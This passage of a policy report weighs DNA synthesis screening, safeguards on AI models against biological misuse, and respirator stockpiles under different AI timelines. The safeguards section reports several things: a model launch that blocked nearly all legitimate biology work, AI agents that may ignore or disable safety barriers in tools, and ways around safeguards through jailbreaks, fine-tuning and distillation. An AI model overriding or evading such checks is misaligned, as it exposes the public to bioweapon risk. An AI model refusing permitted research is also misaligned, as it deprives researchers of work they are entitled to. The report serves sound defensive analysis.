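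Checks on customers should stay useful for longer than checks on sequences, because rewriting a sequence doesn't change who is ordering it. A supplier that knows its customers can still ask why someone with no laboratory wants viral genes, even if the genes look unfamiliar. Wittmann and colleagues similarly think that judging short sequences reliably will probably require information about the customer and about other orders.

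This works only if DNA suppliers check every customer, whether or not the software flags the order. Under the 2024 framework, they had to verify a customer only when an order contained a sequence of concern, so if the software missed the sequence, nobody checked the customer either. Checking everyone used to be expensive, but it now costs about a dollar per customer. IFP also proposes a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once and use that proof with every supplier.

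Customer checks can fail because AI can make a false identity more convincing, and a respected scientist with bad intentions would pass. *Beyond sequence similarity* treats them as an independent safeguard that cannot replace sequence screening. Customer checks also become much less useful if customers stop needing a supplier, so benchtop machines may be a greater long-term threat to screening than AI design tools.

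### What screening is worth under each date

The American policy will not take full effect until October 2027. If Congress passed a wider law in 2027, the Commerce Department could take until 2028 to write the rules, and companies would then need time to comply. Europe is on a similar schedule. Broad coverage is therefore unlikely before 2029 or 2030, three or four years from now, even though the screening software already exists.

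Suppose 40% of companies screen today and catch 70% of dangerous orders, and catching an order ends the attempt half the time. Screening then stops about 16% of attackers. Meeting Sentinel Bio's targets would stop 56%, which cuts the number who succeed roughly in half. Suppose half of the total risk comes from people who would need to order DNA, and the rest from governments, laboratory accidents and people who obtain a pathogen some other way. Better screening would then remove about a quarter of the yearly risk. All these inputs are guesses. Experts in the 2025 survey expected a much larger reduction, but from screening and AI safeguards together.

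If screening removes 5% of the risk in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 25% from 2030 on, its benefit depends on the risk path and on when the vulnerable period ends. If transformative AI arrives early and ends the period after 2029, screening lowers the total risk by 0.28 percentage points on the high risk path. If the period lasts until the end of 2036 and the risk follows the middle path, screening lowers it by 1.3 points. Using Righetti's estimate of severity, the expected number of lives saved is about 7,000 in the first case and 33,000 in the second.

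A one-year delay would remove almost three quarters of the benefit if AI arrives early but only a tenth if it arrives late. Someone who expects AI soon should therefore put money into making the existing policy work on time. Congress can fund NIST, and a foundation can pay for independent tests, cheap customer checks and help for suppliers struggling to comply. Someone who expects AI late has more reason to fund the campaign for a law and the neglected work on benchtop machines.

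Maintaining screening matters much more if transformative AI arrives late. If screening's effect halved every three years after 2030, it would avert 0.8 points by the end of 2036 instead of 1.3. Preventing that decline would take continual updates to the list of dangerous sequences, new patches and regular testing. Fewer than 50 people in the world work on DNA synthesis security full-time, and IFP wants five times as many. At an assumed $200,000 each, 250 people would cost $50 million a year, a small sum for a government but a large one for most foundations.

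A British cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that, over 20 years, society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. The return would probably be lower if transformative AI ended the vulnerable period after three years, because companies would have had little time to use the systems they had paid to set up.

### Signs that screening is failing

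Monrad and colleagues do not say what would make them give screening a lower priority, so a funder should decide in advance which signs would lead it to do so.

Audit results are the most direct evidence of how well screening works. In the simplified model, if 80% of companies screened but caught only 60% of the dangerous orders they received, screening would stop 32% of attackers instead of 56%. A first poor result would justify paying to fix the screening software, since its makers have patched it successfully before. If the software kept failing against new designs soon after each patch, it would be better to move money from sequence comparison to customer checks. Auditors can inform funders by publishing industry-wide results, leaving out the names of companies that failed so that attackers can't use them to choose a supplier.

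A funder should also watch how many suppliers remain outside any compulsory scheme. If the American bills still have not passed by the end of 2028 and the European law has been delayed, coverage will probably stay in the range where screening achieves little, and the estimate of 25% from 2030 would be far too high. If, by October 2027, NIST has not verified enough screening software for suppliers to use, that would be an earlier warning.

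Planners should collect figures on how many benchtop machines are in use, how many of those can print without authorisation, and how long a sequence they can make. Manufacturers already know much of this, and regulators could require them to report it confidentially every year. If unscreened machines that could print whole genes became common, planners should sharply lower their estimate of the benefit of screening mail orders, even if every supplier was passing its audits.

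## Safeguards in AI models against biological misuse

Safeguards on AI models, like DNA synthesis screening, work as long as attackers have to go through a supplier. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can check every request, withhold an answer or ban a customer. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The only limits left are those trained into the model, and the user can try to remove them with further training.

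No single safeguard is reliable, even on closed models. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found general ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. It also found that getting around safeguards had become harder over two years, and that a system's resistance usually depended on how much effort its developer had put into protecting it. Leading developers therefore combine several layers of protection, each of which burdens honest users in a different way.

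### The layers and their costs

A developer can remove hazardous biology from a model's training text. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes lists of dangerous topics that SecureBio gave AI developers for this purpose. Most users will never notice the missing knowledge, but a vaccine researcher may need some of it, and the developer can't restore it for just one person.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models refuse the right requests. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 249 of these for everyone and another 149 for everyone except verified researchers. They should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some sound alarming.

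Across 52 models, refusal rates on dangerous prompts ran from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly every model answered nearly all harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 75%. The most cautious models mainly made mistakes on questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a developer can make a model much safer without making it useless to biology students. Refusal rates can also change after release. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts because Google had added a filter around the model, and it still answered as many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict over the same period. Google DeepMind also sets formal capability thresholds above which models need stronger protection, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

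*Classifiers* are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and step in when they detect a restricted topic. They can also hinder legitimate users, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic thought the model could give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else, and its classifiers were not yet precise, so it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. People who asked about their own blood tests could get an answer from a weaker model instead. Researchers complained loudly, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported.

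In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier that diverts biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model, which cut these diversions by about 85%. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Average scores can hide how much safeguards hinder researchers in particular fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Despite this small difference, a virologist using Fable 5.2 could have nearly all of their questions blocked.

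Developers monitor accounts for patterns that a single conversation would not reveal, so they have to keep records. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. A drug company with unpublished research may dislike this, and Anthropic is working on a version that would monitor records stored in the customer's own systems.

The last layer is vetted access, which lets professionals get answers that the other layers block. Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. OpenAI has one scheme for its ordinary models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes that model's two access tiers, which have different safeguards.

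Vetting takes time and favours large institutions in rich countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, GPT-Rosalind was at first open only to approved American companies. American university laboratories can now apply. A good virologist at a small laboratory in Lagos may find it much harder to get access, and might need the model most during an outbreak. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that blanket limits on capability also sacrifice the models' usefulness for vaccine design, diagnostics and surveillance, which are themselves a form of biosecurity.

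### Five cases from Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme. Anthropic believes this is the first account any company has published of possible biological weapons work on its own platform.

One investigation began when a classifier blocked a grant application for experiments that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to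 other companies' more permissive models.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this work, and Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given limited, mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two researchers studying venoms and toxins were largely able to work without being blocked. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the venom and toxin research could have led to painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably separate the two uses, and that developers should offer such capabilities only to users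 they have verified.

Monitoring could not show what the scientists intended, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, quoted by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, says that the pathogens are current threats to public health and that military laboratories also study disease to protect their own troops. He would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country had a weapons programme before judging whether the work belonged to one. Their covert access might suggest secrecy or just a wish to use the best tools.

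A company can monitor only its own systems. Anthropic did not report whether the rival model answered the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These cases are weak evidence about the lone attackers and small groups in Righetti's risk model, because all five involved professional scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. The cases are better evidence of how quickly a determined user switches to a less restricted model.

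### Biological AI models

Biological AI models mostly lack even these safeguards. In one survey of 375 AI-enabled biological tools, only 3% had any. Many developers are academics who routinely publish their software. In December 2025, for example, the University of Washington open-sourced RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool about ten times as fast as its predecessor. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes it as more a refinement than a fundamental shift. Keeping a leading tool closed may not delay open alternatives for long. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* for the previous winter, an open competitor to Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after it.

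Researchers from several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. The researchers are particularly worried about training data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

Some developers have tried leaving dangerous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across all life, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that this protection may be incomplete, because users may be able to recover part of what was missing by training the model further. NTI reports that the models still struggle to predict the effects of viral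 mutations, which provides some protection for now.

These tools have also been hard to use, because a user had to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the results. The Forum warns that general AI agents can increasingly do this work for untrained people, and may be able to rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that barriers built into a single tool will not be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

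The Forum therefore wants safeguards on the agent as well as the tool. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, logging and human review. Monitoring would have to cover an agent's code and tool use, because the purpose of the work may not be clear from any single message. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biological tasks, suggests giving accredited researchers access to some of these abilities while blocking everyone from getting help with evading DNA screening.

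When an AI agent uses biological tools that have no safeguards of their own, the company running the agent is responsible for preventing misuse. If the agent is an open-weight model, nobody has that responsibility. RAND has tested how well agents use biological tools, and the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that open-weight models did surprisingly well, with the Chinese model GLM-5.1 the most successful. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so the test can't show which models are most capable, though an attacker would care more about which ones complied.

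### How far behind open-weight models are

Even perfect safeguards on every closed model would keep a given ability from the public only until an open-weight model caught up. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on a general index of capability. In October it found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with the four to seven months AISI had found.

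*How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Public tests probably understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. There seems to be no published estimate of the gap for biology, but six months is a reasonable guess, with a range from four to ten.

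All of these figures describe abilities that open-weight models have already matched. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the best open-weight model in June 2026 equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the newest closed model was well ahead of both. Open-weight models could take longer to match that newest model.

It could also be shorter, because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one (*distillation*). Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude by the largest of them, Alibaba, between May and July. Several of these laboratories publish open-weight models. In Anthropic's own experiments, the copied model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards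 did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to distillation, but its experiments suggest that blocking biology questions might not keep biological ability from spreading.

Open-weight models have already reached capability levels that once worried experts. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for OpenAI's o3. In 2025, o3 matched the virologists, a result that experts had expected to come with a yearly risk of 1.5%. The index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6 may still be worse at virology. Its safeguards are unlikely to offset the risk from its capabilities, since even the most cautious open-weight model SecureBio tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

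Written tests may soon stop showing the gap between AI models in biology. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens.

### What six months is worth

The risk paths used so far already assume that the leading closed models have safeguards. To find out what those safeguards are worth, suppose that developers removed them. Everyone would get each new ability about six months sooner, and each year's danger would arrive six months early. The risk averted by keeping the safeguards is then roughly

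*V* = *d*(*r*ₑ − *r*ₛ)

where *d* is the delay in years, *r*ₛ is the yearly risk at the start of the period and *r*ₑ is the yearly risk at its end. On the middle path the risk rises from 0.2% in 2027 to 0.7% from 2030, so a six-month delay averts 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 percentage points. The table pairs early arrival with the high path and late arrival with the middle path.

| Gap between closed and open-weight models | Early arrival, period ends after 2029 (points averted) | Late arrival, period ends after 2036 (points averted) |
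|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 6 months | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10 months | 0.67 | 0.42 |

At six months, the safeguards would save about 10,000 lives in expectation if transformative AI arrives early and 6,000 if it arrives late. These estimates are generous because they assume that AI causes the whole rise in risk and that the safeguards never fail. If the safeguards stopped only half of the dangerous use, the estimates would be half as large.

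Safeguards are worth no more over a long period than over a short one, because they delay the danger only once, however long they are maintained. After the risk levels off, a six-month delay provides no further benefit. If the risk instead kept climbing to 1.5% by 2036, the same delay would be worth 0.65 percentage points.

Better synthesis screening, by comparison, averted 0.28 points in the early case and 1.3 in the late one.

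The calculation leaves out what defenders do with the extra time. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that Anthropic gave software defenders more time by releasing Mythos early to selected companies and government agencies, but that this depended on one company's choice. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar effort in biology, in which OpenAI gives advanced models to vetted partners who are building defences.

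Most physical defences take much longer than six months to build, so a six-month delay helps most when the work is already under way. For example, if a factory will open in early 2028, it helps a good deal if a dangerous ability becomes widely available that summer instead of at the start of the year.

### Safeguards that survive release

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up classifiers, monitoring and vetting. Refusals remain at first, but further training can weaken them. Adding knowledge the model lacks should be harder, because someone has to find the right material and train the model on it.

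In 2025, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and AISI trained models with about 7 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million *tokens* (word fragments) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The models were also very small by current standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter removed.

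If filtering kept a dangerous ability out of open-weight models for one more year, it would add 0.8 points under early arrival and 0.5 under late arrival by the formula, twice the value of the present six-month gap. Almost every developer of a leading open-weight model would have to take part, because one capable model trained on unfiltered data would undo most of the benefit. Most of these developers are Chinese companies competing with one another.

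### Lead time and funding

Classifiers are among the quickest biosecurity measures to improve. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's classifier, retrained it and tested it in several weeks. Filtering training data takes longer because it has no effect until a developer trains the next model from scratch, and it doesn't change models people have already downloaded.

Developers pay for most of this work themselves, so a funder should look for work they leave undone, such as independent testing. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. Gounder quotes a post in which Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, notes that no US government policy requires developers to have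 their models evaluated for biological risks. SecureBio proposes that the government require independent biological testing of any model it buys, and offer some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit to testing and fix the problems it finds.

Rules agreed in advance would also make emergencies less chaotic. After Fable's release, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic shut it down worldwide until the restrictions were lifted.

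Someone who expects transformative AI soon should pay for outside tests of closed models now and help vaccine and detection teams get through vetting, since both can produce results within months. Someone who expects it later has more reason to fund research on filtering and to persuade open-weight developers to use it. That work is more likely to fail, but closed-model safeguards will do little in the 2030s if an unrestricted model is always six months behind.

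## Stockpiling respirators and planning their distribution

If screening and model safeguards both fail, people can still keep a pathogen out of their bodies. The lungs need protecting first, because people have to breathe constantly and, as Snyder-Beattie said in his 80,000 Hours interview, the lungs have roughly 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. Skin is a good barrier, and people can boil water, cook food and disinfect surfaces. Rich countries have mostly ended epidemics spread by dirty water, but respiratory viruses still cause pandemics there. Snyder-Beattie would cover the eyes too, but glasses or a plastic visor are enough for that, while a good mask is much harder to improvise.

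### Five kinds of protection

A surgical mask fits loosely, so some air leaks around its edges, as *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains. An N95 is a tighter-fitting disposable mask whose filter catches at least 95% of test particles. An elastomeric respirator seals better because its rim is flexible silicone or rubber. In a powered respirator, a fan blows filtered air into a hood or mask, so most leaks flow outwards. A full suit carries its own air supply.

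| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Full suit with air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

These figures are rough, and the daily cost of an N95 assumes each one lasts two days. Someone who used a new N95 every day would spend $90 to $180 in six months, more than the price of any elastomeric respirator in the table.

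Powered respirators have loose hoods that need no fit test and work over a beard, according to Direct Relief's *Thousands of Advanced Respirators Reach Health Workers* (2020), which describes a donation of 6,000 respirators to American clinics and hospitals. But 30 million powered respirators would cost at least $18 billion.

The protection factors assume a good fit. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, tells employers to count on a factor of only 10 from an elastomeric half-mask, the same as from an N95, even if the worker has been trained and fit-tested. The figure is deliberately cautious and most wearers do better, but a planner should not assume that everyone gets a factor of 100.

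### What two masks achieve together

Suppose an infected worker's mask lets out one hundredth of the particles they exhale, and a colleague's mask lets in one hundredth of those that reach it. The colleague then inhales one ten-thousandth of what they would have inhaled if neither wore a mask. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles. If both masks fit poorly and each lets through a tenth of the particles, the colleague inhales one hundredth of the unmasked amount.

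This multiplication works only if the masks filter exhaled air. Many older elastomeric respirators let breath out through an unfiltered valve, so a stockpile should hold newer models that filter air in both directions.

People also take masks off. If a mask has protection factor *P* and someone wears it for a share *f* of the time they spend in contaminated air, their real protection factor is

1 / (*f*/*P* + 1 − *f*)

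| Factor while worn | Worn all the time | Worn 99% of the time | Worn 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 |

Five per cent of an eight-hour shift is 24 minutes, about the length of a lunch break. Someone who takes off their mask to eat lunch in contaminated air gains little from replacing a mask that has a protection factor of 100 with one that has a factor of 1,000. They would benefit far more from a clean room to eat in.

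N95s may not be enough in the worst pandemics. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that found they would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. It recommends elastomeric respirators or something better.

### How many people need one

Most people could stay at home for a while if others kept the power, water, food and hospitals running. BlueDot, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, argues that a lockdown would collapse without those services, and that workers who expect to infect their families will not come to work. American plans for an extreme pandemic assume that up to 40% of workers could be absent.

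Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to prevent a collapse run from 12 million to 45 million. Broader definitions give higher numbers, since the whole workforce of every industry that stays open is much larger than a skeleton staff that keeps the electricity on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* uses a figure of about 50 million essential workers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) estimates that 85 million could need N95s, not counting health workers, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor.

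Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie's goal is to stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million by the end of 2027, which requires a price of just under $17 each. The Federation gives a typical price of $20 to $40, at which 30 million would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion.

He is reasonably confident that the price can fall to $10. One existing model is a single piece of moulded medical-grade silicone that needs no assembly. Using food-grade silicone, or one filter instead of two, would make it cheaper. At $10 each, masks for NIOSH's 85 million workers would cost $850 million. BlueDot estimates $1 billion to $20 billion for North America, and the upper figure is enough for a $50 mask for everyone in the United States and Canada.

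Disposable masks cost more and take up much more room than elastomeric respirators. The national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022, enough to give 50 million workers one a day for just under 11 days. Supplying those workers for six months would take nine billion masks, which would cost $4.5 billion at 50 cents each. The Federation estimates that elastomeric respirators need 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s.

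### Fit and comfort

Snyder-Beattie said that the respirator he showed 80,000 Hours fits about 90% of faces without training. If that is right, three million of 30 million workers would still get a poor fit. Suppose their masks cut the particles they inhale by a factor of 5, and everyone else's by a factor of 100. Those three million would then inhale more than two thirds of the particles inhaled by the whole workforce, and improving their fit would do more good than buying better masks for the rest.

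Some of these workers may only need another size or model of mask, or to shave. Others can't wear a tight mask for religious reasons or because of an assistive device. The Federation suggests powered respirators for them, although these can be very loud. At $600 each, three million would cost $1.8 billion, several times the budget for the whole stockpile. Moving some of these workers to jobs where they are alone would be cheaper.

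Fit testing would find the people whose respirators leak, but it is too slow to leave until a pandemic begins. If a test takes 20 minutes, 10,000 testers working eight hours a day would need about four months to test 30 million people. CDC advises employers to stockpile the models on which their workers have already passed a fit test. If a national stockpile held a new model, its managers could follow this advice by sending samples to large employers in advance for fit testing. Many smaller workplaces don't test at all. The National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) describes a NIOSH-funded programme that brings fit testing to workers whose employers have no respirator programme.

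Covid-19 showed that masks are hard to wear for long periods. Montazeri and Sandbrink (2022), in *Innovating Respirators*, list skin reactions, headaches and elaborate routines for putting equipment on and taking it off. BlueDot Narrated's *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* adds that poor designs often reduced protection and made people's work harder. Elastomeric respirators muffle speech, collect condensation and can frighten patients, so many health workers dislike them.

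The Federation, however, cites studies in which workers preferred them to N95s in risky settings. Both findings could be true, because people tolerate more discomfort when they are more afraid. Snyder-Beattie relies on this when he assumes that people would wear the masks properly in a pandemic that killed most of those infected. That assumption is reasonable, but it would be weak for a pandemic like Covid-19, which did great harm without frightening everyone into wearing masks properly.

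### Delivery within a day

Snyder-Beattie wants most critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. A power-plant worker, for example, would wake up to find one on the doorstep. Snyder-Beattie thinks this is feasible because delivery companies already reach most American homes every few days.

Deliveries during Covid-19 were much slower, partly because the equipment had to come from abroad. CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective equipment items* summarises the Government Accountability Office's review of Project Airbridge, under which the government paid for 437 cargo flights between March and June 2020. Flying the goods cut the journey from about 40 days to seven. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 50-fold in 40 days. But only five million of the items flown were N95s, a tenth of one day's supply for 50 million workers.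 In late 2021, congestion was still delaying medical supplies by an average of 37 days.

A domestic stockpile would avoid shipping respirators across the ocean, but someone would still need to know who the critical workers are and where they live, and to find drivers willing to work before their own respirators arrive. The Federation's proposal avoids most of these problems by requiring companies that receive federal preparedness money to keep at least one reusable respirator at work for each critical worker. Each respirator takes up about as much room as a large coffee mug, so an employer with fewer than 50 staff could store them all in one cardboard box.

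Employers could instead pay a manufacturer for the right to buy masks in an emergency. They would not have to store the masks, but their workers would be unprotected while the manufacturer tried to expand production at a time when its own staff might be ill.

Workplace rules could also cause delay. American employers who hand out elastomeric respirators must normally run a full protection programme, including medical evaluations. Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection* (2026) describes an OSHA proposal to drop these evaluations for N95s and loose-fitting powered respirators but keep them for elastomeric ones. The Federation wants OSHA to announce in advance when it would relax its rules, so that employers can distribute masks without waiting for legal advice.

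### How long they last

Snyder-Beattie claims a shelf life of 20 years, based on current testing, though he would like more tests. The Federation says the rubber or silicone part often has a shelf life of ten years and the filters typically five. A 20-year stockpile would therefore need several sets of filters even if every mask lasted that long.

Once in use, the mask's filters last about six months according to Snyder-Beattie, or six to 12 months according to BlueDot. They outlast many disposable ones because they trap particles mechanically instead of relying on an electric charge that fades, though dusty work might clog them sooner. In an 18-month pandemic, each worker would need two or three sets, so a stockpile with one set per mask would run short well before the end.

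A mask's estimated yearly cost depends heavily on its claimed lifetime. Snyder-Beattie's $10 mask costs 50 cents a year over 20 years. The Federation estimates about $3 a year, which matches a $30 mask that lasts ten years. Even $3 a year is small for an employer, since the Federation puts the cost of an infected employee at up to $340 a day, more than 100 times as much.

Expiry dates are only a rough guide to whether a mask still works. *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports NIOSH's recent advice to take 40 masks at random from each production lot, put them through three laboratory tests, and check the storage conditions if any fail. If all 40 pass, the stockpile's manager can be 95% confident that no more than about 7% of the lot is defective. Testing is much cheaper than replacing the lot every five years,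 and safer than assuming it will last for 20.

### Mirror bacteria and home-made respirators

If mirror bacteria, which the immune system might fail to recognise, spread through soil and dust, people would inhale them from the environment. Other people's masks wouldn't help, so a mask with a protection factor of 100 would cut exposure 100-fold, not the 10,000-fold possible when a pathogen spreads between two people who both wear one. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that 100-fold would be enough, but nobody knows how many mirror bacteria the air would contain.

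Some elastomeric masks have protection factors above 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000. But someone who breathes contaminated air without a mask 1% of the time can't get an overall protection factor above 100, whatever mask they use. Workers would therefore need safe indoor spaces whenever they ate or slept. The danger might also never pass, so factories would have to keep making filters.

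A stockpile of 30 million respirators would cover fewer than one American in ten. In an ordinary pandemic, the others could stay at home, but if mirror bacteria were outdoors, they would eventually have to go out for food or repairs. This is the best reason to develop home-made respirators. Snyder-Beattie suggests attaching a vacuum cleaner to an air filter and blowing clean air into a hood worn over a mask. During Covid-19, Edwin Chiu published a design for a powered respirator that people could make with a 3D printer, and warned about the risks of using it.

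Nobody should rely on such a device without testing it, since a leaky hood can feel like a good one. Snyder-Beattie's colleagues want a tested design by the end of 2027 that untrained people could build from common household items, with a protection factor of at least 1,000 over four hours of continuous wear. Meeting that standard under these conditions is harder than meeting it in a workshop. Testing would cost far less than a stockpile, and instructions can reach the whole world in a day.

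### Progress towards the 2027 targets

Snyder-Beattie's team funds ProEquip, which is working to stockpile and distribute enough equipment for essential workers in the United States. There seems to be no public count of the respirators it has stored. To have 30 million by the end of 2027, it would need to add about 2.3 million a month from now. His team also wants at least three countries with a combined population of 500 million to have six months' protection for all their critical workers by then.

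BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on pandemic stockpiles of protective equipment when it surveyed the field. It found enough N95s to protect American health workers for 10 to 20 days and no stockpiles for critical workers in other industries.

Governments have mostly bought disposable masks. Under one contract listed by ASPR, the federal agency that runs the national stockpile, the US government paid $20.1 million for 38 million N95s and the capacity to make them. Those masks are less than one day's supply for 50 million workers. The same sum would buy about a million elastomeric respirators at $20 each, which would last a million workers for months.

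The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (2024) describes an April 2024 meeting on a national strategy that would encourage the federal government to stockpile reusable respirators and hospitals to use more of them. Federal policy now seems to be moving away from mask stockpiles. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says the national stockpile prioritises specialised medicines and supplies, many of which companies don't normally sell, and encourages states to build their own stocks. But according to the Federation, many states had already begun getting rid of the equipment they bought in 2020.

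Philanthropists are trying to change this by funding advocacy. Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes grants to groups that argue for better respirators. Advocacy could eventually bring in far more money than a foundation can spend, but it is unlikely to put 30 million masks in warehouses within 13 months. The United States will probably miss the target unless ProEquip is much further along than public information suggests or a large buyer appears soon.

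### What a stockpile is worth under each date

The share of risk that a stockpile would remove is a guess. Suppose airborne pathogens account for 80% of expected deaths, workers have a 50% chance of getting their masks in time and wearing them properly, and the masks would then prevent 30% of those deaths. Multiplying these gives a 12% reduction in expected deaths. The table again pairs early arrival with the high-risk path and late arrival with the middle one.

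| Stockpile protects people from | Early arrival, period ends after 2029 (points averted) | Late arrival, period ends after 2036 (points averted) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 2029 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0.59 |

Delaying the stockpile by a year loses about 40% of its benefit if transformative AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. Someone who expects AI soon should buy masks that factories already make, even at $25 each. Someone who expects it late can spend a year developing the $10 model, which would save $450 million on 30 million masks.

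Better AI should not make respirators less effective, but their materials age. Filters bought in 2027 would expire in 2032, and if nobody replaced them, the benefit under late arrival would fall from 0.68 points to about 0.35. If transformative AI arrived early, the original filters would outlast the vulnerable period.

These figures cover only American deaths because an American stockpile would do little for people in other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a funder who cares equally about everyone should value an American stockpile much less than the table suggests, or pay for masks in several countries. Synthesis screening has an advantage here because preventing an epidemic protects people everywhere.

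Natural pandemics considerably strengthen the case for respirators. Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. Suppose a $500 million stockpile of 30 million masks would prevent only 5% of the deaths in a similar pandemic, or 60,000. At the 2.7% yearly risk derived from the Center for Global Development's estimate, the stockpile would save an average of about 3,200 American lives over 2028 and 2029 combined, at roughly $150,000 each. If it lasted until the end of 2036, it would save about 14,600, at $34,000 each.

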